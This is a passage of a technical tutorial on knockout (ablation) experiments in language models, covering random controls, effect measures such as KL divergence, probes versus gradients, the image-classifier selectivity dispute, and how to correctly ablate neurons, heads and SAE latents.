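# Knocking out single components of a language model: random controls, effect measures and what they show about cause

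## The parts of a language model and what it means to knock one out

Ablation, or knockout, tests whether a neural network uses one of its parts. Researchers remove the part's contribution while the network runs and measure how much the output changes. The method resembles older ones in biology, where researchers delete a gene or silence a small region of the brain and see what the animal can no longer do. In work on language models, researchers usually use ablation after finding a part that looks meaningful, such as a neuron that is active on city names, to learn whether the model's predictions depend on it.

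Almost any damage to a network changes its output somewhat, so the size of the change means little on its own. Researchers therefore also remove randomly chosen parts of the same size and compare the results.

### From a prompt to a next-token distribution

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Nearly all current models are transformers. For example, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, ran the prompt "Diagnostic services play an" through Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer with 32 layers whose weights anyone can download. The model gave "essential" a probability of 0.75.

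The computation starts with a table lookup that replaces each token with a vector, here a list of 4,096 numbers. The layers then update these vectors one after another. Every layer has an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, and each block computes a new vector and adds it to what is already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. Write $h_0$ for a token's first vector, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ for the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks in layer $k$. After $L$ layers the stream at that position is

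$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (a_k + m_k).$$

(The formula leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.) Because the total is a sum, removing a block means dropping its term. Later blocks compute their outputs from the stream, so deleting $m_5$ also changes $a_6$, $m_6$ and all later outputs.

Attention blocks move information between positions, and each consists of heads that work in parallel. At the position of "an", a head computes a weight for every token so far, forms a weighted average of vectors derived from those positions, and adds the result to the stream at "an". Without attention, the model would have to predict the next word from "an" alone, without "Diagnostic services". Programmers usually write the heads of one layer as a single matrix operation, but Elhage and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to running them separately and adding their outputs. One can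 therefore delete a head without changing the others in its layer.

An MLP block works on one position at a time. In its textbook form it computes

$$m = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. A neuron is one row of $W_1$ together with the matching column of $W_2$. The row turns the current stream into a single number, the neuron's activation. The column is a fixed vector, and the neuron adds that vector to the stream in proportion to its activation. Llama models have a gated version of the formula, in which a further set of weights scales each activation, but the block's output is still a sum over neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 of them in every layer.

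After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at "an" by a final matrix, which yields one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Together, these probabilities make up the next-token distribution, which a knockout experiment compares before and after the removal. Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, "essential", "important" and "crucial", with logits 3, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If one neuron supplied 2 of the 3 points for "essential", removing its contribution changes the logits to 1, 1 and 0 and the probabilities to 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. The probability of "crucial" almost quadruples even though its logit does not change.

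### The units that researchers label

Here, a component is any part of the model that a researcher can alter on its own. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the usual choices, which range from whole layers to attention heads and single neurons. Neurons are part of the architecture, so researchers need no extra tool to find them, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity.

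For this reason much work since 2023 has looked at directions instead. A direction is a fixed vector in the space of activations, and its strength on a given input is the length of the activation's projection onto it. A concept may correspond to a direction that mixes thousands of neurons. One common tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on activations recorded at one place in the model. Its encoder converts an activation $h$ into a long list of numbers $z_i$, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions $d_i$:

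$$h \approx \sum_i z_i d_i.$$

Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises lists with many active entries. Each entry is called a latent. The SAE in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) has 131,072 latents for a single layer of the model GPT-OSS-20B. The reconstruction is never exact, so a latent is a unit in a description of the model and only approximately a unit of the model itself.

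Researchers preferred latents partly because they believed neurons were too mixed to be worth studying, a belief that has since weakened. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject. When they froze all but about 200 MLP neurons at their average activations, the model kept nearly all of its preference for the correct verb form. Circuits of SAE latents were no smaller.

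A component of any kind usually gets its label from the inputs on which it is most active. A researcher runs the model over a large body of text, records the component's activation on every token, and looks for what the passages with the highest values share. According to *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), Bills and colleagues automated this for neurons in 2023 by having a language model write the description, and Bricken and colleagues applied the same procedure to SAE latents that year. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a typical check, in which a language model is given only the description and predicts on which tokens of another text the latent will be active. Listing the five tokens that produced the highest activations takes less compute, because no language model has to write a description. On about 83.5 million tokens of mathematical text, this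 method labeled 99% of the GPT-OSS-20B latents; the rest never became active.

All of these procedures concern when a component is active, and none of them changes the component. A label can therefore predict activity very well without showing whether that activity affects the output.

### Watching a value and setting it

Two quantities can be correlated without either one affecting the other. *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, by Millière and Buckner, gives the example of block letters spelling a word that are thrown into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might be able to read the word from the ripples, but that would not be evidence that the pond uses the word in any way.

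*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Suppose the activations at some layer accurately predict whether a language model will refuse a request. These activations may cause the refusal. Or an earlier layer may encode another concept that affects both these activations and, by a separate route, the refusal. The prediction would be equally accurate in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher has to overwrite the activations and see whether the model refuses more or less often.

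Setting a value from outside in this way is an intervention. The usual notation is $do(z = z_2)$: the component $z$ takes the value $z_2$ regardless of what its own inputs would have produced, and everything downstream computes as normal. If $m$ is some measurement of the output on prompt $x$, and $z_1$ is the component's ordinary value, then the effect of the intervention in Mueller and colleagues' notation is

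$$m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2)).$$

Ablation replaces a component's output with a value $z_2$ that contains none of the component's information about the prompt. The simplest choice of $z_2$ is zero, but there are several others.

Researchers can run a language model on the same input with and without a component and compare the outputs. Few objects of causal study allow such a direct comparison. Medical trials compare groups because the same patient cannot both take a drug and not take it at the same moment. Neuroscientists can record and disturb only a fraction of a brain's cells. In an artificial network, as *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) emphasises, researchers can observe and change every unit under any experimental condition. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) uses the formal tools of causal modelling to show that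 the input and the intervention together determine all activations and outputs. A chatbot may give different answers to the same question because its software draws each token at random from the next-token distribution. For the same input, the distribution itself is the same on every run, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware.

So the effect of knocking out one component on one prompt is a single number with no sampling error. The statistics in a knockout study deal with the chance introduced by choosing the prompts and the random components.

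### The experiment in four steps

The prompt about diagnostic services belongs to a study that contains the whole procedure in miniature.

1. Choose the target component. Shilov and colleagues took a group of six MLP neurons, one in each of six layers between layer 2 and layer 14. Their search through ten million prompts had flagged these neurons as influential on the same inputs, nearly all of them ending in the article "an".
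2. Remove it. They set the six activations to zero at the last position of the prompt.
3. Measure the change in the output. They did this on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", which they had sampled without regard to whether the neurons mattered there. Their main measure was KL divergence, a number that is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The median was 4.99. The token that the intact model had ranked first had an average probability of 0.57, and the removal shifted that probability by 0.42 on average.
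4. Repeat the removal with random components. Six randomly selected neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged, with KL divergences concentrated near zero.

On "Diagnostic services play an", the leading prediction went from "essential" to "crucial", a word that cannot follow "an".

Researchers run the last step to find out whether removing any similar part would have had as large an effect. If a knockout gives a KL divergence of 0.5 and random removals of the same size give 0.01, the target's effect is unusually large. If the random removals give 0.6, the experiment shows only that the network is sensitive to this kind of damage, and the result doesn't support the target's label. Researchers can't guess in advance how much random removals will matter. Millière and Buckner recount that early connectionist researchers disabled units at random and found that performance declined gradually.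 Later studies found that many attention heads in trained transformers can be switched off with little visible effect. Yet experiments often omit the random comparison. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists the lack of baselines, including random ones, as one of the field's persistent weaknesses.

The gap in the "an" experiment is so wide that the choice of control hardly seems to matter. In most experiments the gap is narrower, and the ways in which the random components resemble the target matter a good deal.

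### Necessity and sufficiency

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if it can produce the behaviour alone. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate both in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer activates when it receives "Nobel" and "Peace" together, and raises the logit of "Prize".

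Replacing the head's output on "Nobel Peace" with its output on random words stops the model from predicting "Prize", so the head is necessary. If the model instead runs on random words, but the neuron alone is given the activation it had on "Nobel Peace", the model predicts "Prize", so the neuron is sufficient. The head would fail this second test because the neuron can't use the head's information about "Nobel" without "Peace".

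Knocking out a target tests necessity. Testing sufficiency means keeping the target and removing other components. Shilov and colleagues also did this, keeping their six neurons and four others that are influential on a large share of all prompts, and setting the rest of the 86,016 neurons in the same six layers to zero. The median KL divergence was 0.053. A low value could also mean that the model doesn't need those layers after "an", so they also removed the six and kept only the four, and the median rose to 3.15. The test still shows sufficiency only in a limited sense, because the attention heads and the other 26 layers ran normally throughout.

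A component may be necessary for some inputs and not others, so a finding of necessity holds only for the inputs tested. A few of the 8,000 predictions barely changed when the six neurons were removed, including some in stock phrases such as "to give you an example". A component can also be sufficient without being necessary, as when two heads can each do the same job and removing either one changes nothing. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) points out that necessity also does not reveal what information a component carries or why the model needs it. The damage after "an" shows that the predictions depend on the six neurons, but the claim that these neurons promote words beginning with a vowel needs separate evidence, in this case the kind of word that replaced "essential".

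## Why a readable label does not show that the model uses the component

A neuron could be active almost only on city names for several reasons. Later layers may use its output to raise the probability of words that tend to follow a city. The neuron may instead duplicate another component, with later layers responding mainly to that component and hardly at all to the neuron. Or the token "Paris" may activate the neuron and separately lead other parts of the model to predict "France".

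The label "city names" is accurate in all three cases, but setting the neuron to zero changes the prediction substantially only in the first.

A high score for the label doesn't show that the model uses the latent. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses the benchmark SAEBench, where the score is the share of new text sequences for which a language model correctly predicts from the label whether the latent will be active. Replacing the latent's direction with a vector of zeros would remove its contribution to the reconstruction but leave the score unchanged.

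Even when a model's true features are known, matching a component to one of them does not show that the model uses the component. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), one SAE recovered the known features of a toy model with a precision of 1.00. The paper still classes this as correlational evidence, because the encoder may fail to activate a correctly placed direction when its feature is present. Researchers often treat correlational evidence as evidence of use. According to *CRANE* (2026), studies of language-specific neurons in multilingual models typically take a neuron's preference for one language as a sign that the model needs it for that language.

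### The selectivity dispute, 2018–2020

The problem first drew sustained attention in work on image classifiers, where researchers had found units that respond to cat faces or human bodies. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, tested whether such units matter more than others. They trained a small network on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), an 11-layer convolutional network on small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects. A unit in a convolutional network is a feature map, which applies one filter at every place in the image. They measured how strongly each unit prefers one class with a selectivity index from neuroscience,

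$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on its favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ its average on all the others. A unit that averages 0.9 on sevens and 0.1 on the other digits has an index of 0.8. The index is 1 for a unit that is active on one class only and 0 for a unit that is equally active on all.

They then set units to zero one at a time and recorded how much the loss on test images rose. On the digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in loss from removing it was 0.095, close to zero. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to raise the loss less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was none in the later layers. In the ImageNet network, too, removing selective units did no more harm than removing unselective ones. The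 results were similar when they replaced the index with mutual information, which also counts a unit's information about several classes. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods based on highly selective units may be misleading. They added that they had studied only selectivity for classes and could not tell whether the result would hold for features such as textures.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that the result depended on averaging over all classes. They removed units from networks trained on ImageNet and on Places, a dataset with 365 kinds of scene. Removing a unit that responded to beds from a Places network lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy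 on the waterfall class by 50 points. Since each class makes up 1/365 of the test images, a 50-point drop in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.14 points.

Among 365 classes, some class will show a sizeable drop by chance, so the largest drop overstates a unit's importance. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activation space at random, removed directions along the rotated axes, and took the largest class drop in the same way. Removing the original units caused larger worst-class drops than removing the random directions.

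They also confirmed the earlier finding that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to the overall damage from removing it. Selectivity was a good guide to the largest drop in any one class, however, and helped to predict which class that would be. A simple classifier trained on the selectivity of units in three networks correctly predicted the worst-hit class for 38% of units in two further networks, compared with about 0.3% for uniform guessing. It was wrong for the other 62%, so even here a label only suggested which class to check. Averages can hide specific effects in language models too, since a neuron that matters only after city names can leave the average loss on ordinary text almost unchanged.

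Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, questioned what ablating a trained network can show. A network is trained with all its units present, so removing one afterwards shows how that network performs without it, but not whether networks need to learn selective units. They therefore intervened on training by adding a term $-\alpha\,\mu_{SI}$ to the usual loss, where $\mu_{SI}$ is the average selectivity of the network's units. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it.

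In an 18-layer network for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, penalising selectivity with $\alpha = -1$ lowered its average from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At $\alpha = -3$, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy returned to its normal level. A 20-layer network for CIFAR-10 lost only about two points of accuracy when selectivity fell by a factor of 20. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, and at $\alpha = 5$ accuracy on Tiny ImageNet was about 25%. The penalty could in principle have shifted selectivity from single units to combinations of units, but the most selective linear combinations found in a search had also become less selective.

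So networks can classify images about as well with few selective units. This fits the result about beds, because a network that could have learned to recognise bedrooms another way may still depend on the bed unit it did learn. A knockout tests for that dependence only in the network being studied. In the position paper *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) applied this to how researchers state their claims. The hypothesis that ablating curve-selective neurons lowers accuracy on round objects in proportion to the neurons' selectivity is stronger than the finding that a network contains such neurons. Researchers can also compare the loss in accuracy with the loss from removing a "curve" direction that mixes many neurons.

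### A truth probe in a language model

Linear probes on language models raise the same problem. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, with weights trained to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied the SAE latents behind a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to answer incorrectly when judging factual statements "True" or "False".

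One ranking of the latents used the overlap $|w^\top d_i|$ between the probe's weights $w$ and the latent's direction $d_i$. The other used the gradient of the model's answer, which is how fast the gap between the logits of "True" and "False" changes with the latent's activation. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings. That is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but most of the probe's top latents had no special influence on the answer.

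The ablation results matched the gradient results. Removing 16 latents that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing equally large sets that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped about 6%, and removing random latents flipped 1%. On statements not used in the ranking, the gap was narrower, with 12.2% of answers flipped by removing shared latents and 8.5% by removing probe-only latents. Removing the probe-only latents shifted the probe's own output by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared ones.

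Among 800 statements, removing the shared latents changed the model's answer from "True" to "False" 86 times and from "False" to "True" 4 times, and its answers became no more accurate. The latents labelled "truth" therefore seem to push the model towards answering "True", whether or not that is correct.

### Why recorded activations leave the effect open

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain why such rankings can differ from the effects of interventions. They consider every score that depends only on recorded activations and outputs, such as correlations, probe weights and differences in average activation between two groups of prompts.

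Let $H$ be the activations that a prompt produces at one layer, and let $F(H)$ be the log-probability of the correct answer that the rest of the model computes from them. An intervention replaces $H$ with $H + \Delta$. Zero-ablating a latent sets $\Delta$ at each position to the negative of the latent's contribution, which is its activation times its direction.

A made-up case with two prompts shows the difficulty. Suppose the activation consists of two numbers, the prompts produce $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 2)$, and the outputs are 0.2 and 0.6. Both of these functions fit the record exactly:

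$$F_A(x) = 0.2\,x_1, \qquad F_B(x) = 0.2\,x_1 + 5\,(x_2 - 2).$$

Setting the second number to zero leaves the output of $F_A$ unchanged and lowers the output of $F_B$ by 10. The second number never varied in the record, so no statistic computed from the record can distinguish the two functions.

Proposition 1 of Guo and colleagues is the general version. Let $V$ contain all directions in which the observed activations differ from one another, together with their combinations, and let $\zeta$ be a vector at right angles to all of them. For any observed activation $x_1$, the function

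$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta^\top (x - x_1)$$

equals $F$ on every observed activation, because $x - x_1$ lies in $V$ and the added term is zero there. Every discovery score therefore comes out the same for $F_\zeta$ as for $F$. But the average effect of an intervention changes by $\bar u^\top \zeta$, where $\bar u$ is the average edit. If any part of $\bar u$ lies outside $V$, a suitable $\zeta$ can make the effect any number at all, positive or negative.

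The experiments compared prompts with the same task, answer and length, because otherwise a probe would mostly pick up differences between answers and lengths. This left at most 11 prompts in a group. Eleven points differ from one another in at most 10 independent directions, while Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 numbers at every position. Across the four models, the median share of an ablation's average edit that fell outside those observed directions was between 99.4% and 99.8%.

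Larger groups would cover more directions, and if natural activations varied in every direction, the proposition would leave nothing undetermined. Guo and colleagues make no claim about how far the activations of all possible prompts extend. Although $F_\zeta$ is hypothetical, a researcher has one particular model with known weights, so the problem has a practical solution. The weights determine how the output responds in directions that no prompt has covered, but the researcher has to compute this from the model, since the recordings don't contain it.

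### How a probe's prediction differs from the effect

The simplest such computation uses the gradient $\nabla F(H)$, which lists how fast the output changes as each number in $H$ changes. Multiplying the edit by the gradient and averaging over prompts gives a first-order estimate of the intervention's effect,

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\big].$$

One backward pass per prompt gives the gradient, and the same gradient works for all latents. Researchers have used this method under the name attribution patching since 2023.

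A probe can also produce a prediction. Fit a straight line that relates the output to a latent's score at the last position of the prompt, and multiply its slope by the average change in that score under the intervention. Call the result $\rho(\Delta)$. Theorem 1 states that the difference between the two predictions is exactly

$$\rho(\Delta) - \alpha(\Delta) = s + c - e.$$

The Stein residual $s$ arises when the output is a curved function of the activations. The slope of a line fitted to the observed points then differs from the function's average slope at those points.

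The omitted-variable term $c$ arises because a latent's activity rises and falls with other activity, so the probe's slope for the latent includes the effect of everything that varies with it. An intervention changes the latent alone. For example, the probe gives a large slope to the neuron that duplicates another component, but removing that neuron has no effect.

A calculation from averages omits the term $e$, the covariance between the edit and the gradient. Zero ablation changes the activations most on prompts where the latent is most active, and the output may be unusually sensitive on those same prompts.

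Guo and colleagues give a small example of each term. The last column of the table adds the exact average change in the output, which follows from the formulas.

| Activations, equally likely | Output | Edit | Source of the gap | Probe | Gradient | Exact change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1 | $x^3$ | add 1 | $s = -2$ | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| two identical numbers | $x_2$ | add 1 to $x_1$ only | $c = 1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
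| 0 or 2 | $x^2/4$ | set to 0 | $e = -\tfrac12$ | −½ | −1 | −½ |

In the top row, the outputs at −1 and 1 are −1 and 1, so the line has slope 1, while the curve has slope 3 at both points. In the bottom row, which is an ablation, the probe happens to be right and the gradient is wrong by a factor of two. A gradient describes the response to a very small change, but setting an activation to zero can be a large change. The theorem therefore shows how the predictions differ, but not which is closer to the truth for a full ablation.

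Real SAE latents add a source of error because many are active at only a few positions in a prompt. If a latent is never active at the last position, ablating it never changes the score there, so a probe fitted to that position predicts no effect, whatever the ablation does at other positions. On GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, the probe predicted a negligible effect and the gradient a non-negligible one for about a third of the latents studied, nearly always because the latent was inactive at the last position.

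### The "Turkish" example

Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Guo and colleagues used FDFI, a statistical method that estimates each latent's importance from recorded data while allowing for overlap between latents, to rank latents for the task of naming a country's language. The method selected 39 latents. Latent 102779 ranked first, with a test statistic of 12.2, and latent 99439 ranked 23rd, with 6.5.

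Setting the top-ranked latent to zero moved the probability from 0.349 to 0.353. Setting the 23rd-ranked latent to zero raised it to 0.403, although this edit was only a quarter as large. Converted into probabilities, the gradients had predicted about 0.352 for the top-ranked latent and 0.41 for the 23rd.

So the latent with the stronger effect lowered the probability of the correct answer on this prompt. A component can be active where a behaviour occurs and still work against it. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) identifies 27,122 neurons whose activity distinguishes literary prose from AI-generated text, and similarly reports that removing such neurons often improved the literary quality of the model's writing. The paper suggests that they may encode constraints or corrections.

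The example is only an illustration. Guo and colleagues picked it after seeing their overall results. Their selection rule was limited to tasks where gradients had beaten FDFI, and this was the only case that qualified. The effects were also smaller on the other two prompts they show. Ablating latent 99439 raised "Arabic" from 0.448 to 0.462 for "Most people in Lebanon speak", and raised "Italian" from 0.622 to 0.629 for a sentence about Italy. None of these ablations changed the model's top answer.

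### Gradients against real ablations

In the systematic test, Guo and colleagues ran more than 43,000 ablations, each of a single latent. For each ablation, they compared the actual change in the answer's log-probability with two predictions, one from the gradient on the same prompt and one from a probe.

| Model | Ablations | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Correlation with real change, gradient | Correlation with real change, probe |
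|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1,795 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10,727 | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29,180 | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,782 | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The shares of correct signs cover only ablations that had some effect. The probes do worse than chance because a prediction of exactly zero counts as wrong, and a probe at the last position makes many such predictions. Their low score therefore doesn't show that they tend to predict the opposite sign. Probes that average a latent's score over all positions rarely predict exactly zero, but they have other faults. The effect according to the gradient was typically only 6 to 30% as large as these probes implied, and it had the opposite sign for 16 to 54% of latents, depending on the model and the kind of average.

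Gradients predict the direction of an effect much better than its size, at least on the Gemma models, where the correlations are about 0.6. They also become less reliable as edits grow. In a separate test, Guo and colleagues added multiples of a latent's direction to the activations. For steps of a quarter of a standard deviation, the gradient's prediction was almost exactly right. For steps of five times the latent's maximum activation, the prediction was off by more than half its own value for most latents. Adding up predictions for several latents can also fail. On the prompt about Italy, the gradients predicted that removing ten latents would make "Italian" more likely, but its probability fell from 0.622 to 0.593.

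The same steering experiments show how well each score finds the most influential latent, meaning the candidate with the strongest effect per unit of steering. At a step of one standard deviation, the gradient ranked that latent first in all 28 combinations of model and task. The FDFI statistic did so in 4 and the size of the probe's slope in 2, while random choice would succeed in about 3. At the largest steps, the gradient ranked the right latent first in 5 combinations.

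This comparison used the same prompts for the gradients and for the steering. A second test checked whether the advantage holds on new prompts. It divided each task's prompts into five parts, used four to choose up to ten latents by each method, and ablated those latents on the fifth. Ablating the sets chosen by gradient changed the answer's log-probability more than ablating sets chosen by correlation, by a rank test or by the probe's slope in all 28 combinations, and more than ablating sets chosen by difference in average activation in 24. The effect was larger than with FDFI's sets in 23 combinations, but it was smaller on average on Gemma-2-2B, and the confidence interval for the overall difference included zero. FDFI's latents were chosen on a separate and larger collection of prompts.

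The measure somewhat favours the gradient method, which selects the set with the largest predicted effect, because sets score higher the larger their actual effect. A large effect on the answer could also come from latents that disturb the model generally. The comparison included no randomly chosen sets, so it ranks the methods but does not show how far any of them exceeds the effect of knocking out a random set.

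### What recorded activations are good for

Recorded activations are still a sensible place to start, because a model may have hundreds of thousands of latents and a discovery score reduces them to a list short enough to test. Guo and colleagues themselves took the candidates for most of their experiments from FDFI. Using the recorded activations better also gives better candidates. In the study of the truth probe, Tiwari and colleagues also selected latents by combining how active each one is with how closely it aligns with the probe. Removing 16 of these latents flipped 17.6% of answers, against 6.1% for the 16 most closely aligned latents.

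*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) used prompts that require GPT-2 to name the person who receives something. It found ten latents at layer 9 that each respond when one particular name fills that role, treated them as candidates, and ablated them on new prompts. Removing a latent reduced the model's preference for the correct name by an average of 0.67 logits when that latent's name was the answer, and had essentially no effect otherwise. The labels correctly indicated where the effect would appear, but not how much the model depended on the latents. With all ten removed, the average preference over all prompts fell only from 3.71 to 3.32 logits, and the model still chose the right name 98.4% of the time.

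For some purposes, it is enough to know when a component is active. Someone who wants a warning whenever a text turns to a certain subject can use a latent that reliably responds to it, even if ablating that latent changes nothing. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes readable units for which ablating any one changes the next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats. The paper attributes the small effects to redundancy and argues that a unit's activity is still good evidence for the presence of a feature that the model uses.

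## How to remove one component: where to cut and what to put in its place

To ablate a component, a researcher must find a point in the computation where its contribution is still separate from everything else, and choose a value to replace it. A mistake at either step can produce a large effect that has little to do with the component. The usual tool is a hook, a small function that runs whenever the computation reaches a chosen point and can overwrite the numbers there. A hook doesn't change the weights, so removing it restores the original model.

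### Neurons and whole blocks

A neuron's activation is a single number until $W_2$ turns it into a vector, so the hook should overwrite it before that step. Fixing the activation at a constant $c$ has the same effect as deleting the neuron and adjusting the block's bias, as Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, shows. If $w_j$ is the column of $W_2$ that belongs to neuron $j$, then

$$W_2 a + b_2 \,\Big|_{a_j = c} = W_2' a' + (b_2 + c\,w_j),$$

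where $W_2'$ and $a'$ contain the weights and activations of the other neurons. With $c = 0$ the neuron simply disappears. With any other value it leaves behind the vector $c\,w_j$, which is the same on every prompt.

Heads and MLP blocks also add vectors to the residual stream, so the same reasoning applies to them. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, used this reasoning to shrink GPT-2 small. They either deleted a component's weights or replaced the whole component with a bias equal to its average output. Making the same change with a hook gives the same predictions, but the model stays at full size and runs more slowly than before.

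### Attention heads

Attention heads are easier to remove incorrectly because the attention block mixes their outputs. In GPT-2 small, each of the block's 12 heads produces 64 numbers at each position. The block joins these into a vector of 768 numbers and multiplies it by an output matrix $W_O$. The result also has 768 numbers, but each one combines the outputs of all 12 heads.

A block with two heads that produce one number each shows the problem. Suppose the heads produce 2 and 3, and $W_O$ computes their sum and their difference:

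$$(2,\,3) \;\longrightarrow\; (2+3,\; 2-3) = (5,\,-1).$$

Setting head 1 to zero before this step gives $(0+3,\; 0-3) = (3,-3)$. If a programmer instead sets the first number of the block's finished output to zero, assuming that this number belongs to head 1, the result is $(0,-1)$. The 2 from head 1 still contributes to the second number, and the 3 from head 2 is missing from the first. This also differs from removing head 2, which would give $(2,2)$.

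Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code in which a hook on the attention module mistakenly zeroed a head-sized slice of the module's output. On GPT-2 small, the faulty version ranked the heads quite differently from the correct one. Attaching the hook to the input of $W_O$ fixes the error.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, also cut before the projection, for the further reason that a replacement chosen after it could point in a direction the head can never produce. A head has only 64 numbers to vary, so its output after the projection always lies in a small part of the 768-dimensional stream.

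### Latents and directions

To remove a latent, a researcher edits the activation $h$ that the SAE describes. With the reconstruction error written as $e$, so that $h = \sum_i z_i d_i + e$, Guo and colleagues subtract only the contribution of latent $j$:

$$h' = h - z_j d_j.$$

The other latents and the error $e$ stay in place. Setting $z_j$ to zero inside the SAE and passing the new reconstruction to the next layer would also delete $e$, and for a weakly active latent the missing error could matter more than the missing latent. To give the latent some other value $r$, one adds $(r - z_j)\,d_j$ instead.

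For a direction without an SAE, the standard method is to project it out. If $v$ has length 1, the projection $v^\top h$ is the strength of the direction in $h$, and

$$h' = h - (v^\top h)\,v$$

has none of it left. Using a latent's direction for $v$ does not generally give the same result as ablating the latent, because SAE directions overlap. Take $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, with activations 2 and 5, so that $h = (5, 4)$. Ablating latent 1 gives $(3, 4)$. Projecting out $d_1$ gives $(0, 4)$, which also removes the 3 units that latent 2 contributed along that direction. The projection therefore answers a broader question, and an experiment that tests a label for latent 1 alone should subtract only that latent.

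### Weights

A researcher can also edit the weights. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) describes projecting a direction out of the matrices that write into the residual stream. Each such matrix $W$ becomes

$$W' = (I - vv^\top)\,W,$$

after which its output has no component along $v$, on any prompt or at any position. A hook that projects $v$ out at one layer is weaker, since later blocks can write the direction back. The weight edit has a gap of its own if it skips the table of token vectors, because the stream may then already contain $v$ at the start.

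Other experiments overwrite a selection of individual weights. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) compares replacing them with zero and with three kinds of average. The KL divergence typically differed from the zeroing result by about 2% with the average of the whole matrix, 17% with row averages and 55% with column averages. Weight edits and activation patching, which copies an activation from another prompt, can also give conflicting results for a component when the model has several routes to the same output.

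### At which tokens to cut

A component has a separate activation at every position of the prompt. Overwriting only the activation at the last position tests the component's direct contribution to the next prediction. That was enough for the six neurons of Shilov and colleagues, which act on the word after "an". But a neuron for city names is active at "Paris" in "Paris is the capital of", and any influence it has on the prediction must travel from there to "of" through later attention heads. Overwriting it only at "of" would miss this influence, so the usual default is to overwrite a component at every position.

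Like Guo and colleagues, Li and Janson leave the activations at the first position unchanged. Li and Janson start every prompt with the same padding token. Since a token can't attend to later tokens, the activations at the padding token are identical for all prompts and contain no information about any of them. Heads may still attend to it when nothing else in the prompt is relevant. Overwriting its activations would disturb this behavior without deleting any information about the prompt.

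### Four replacement values

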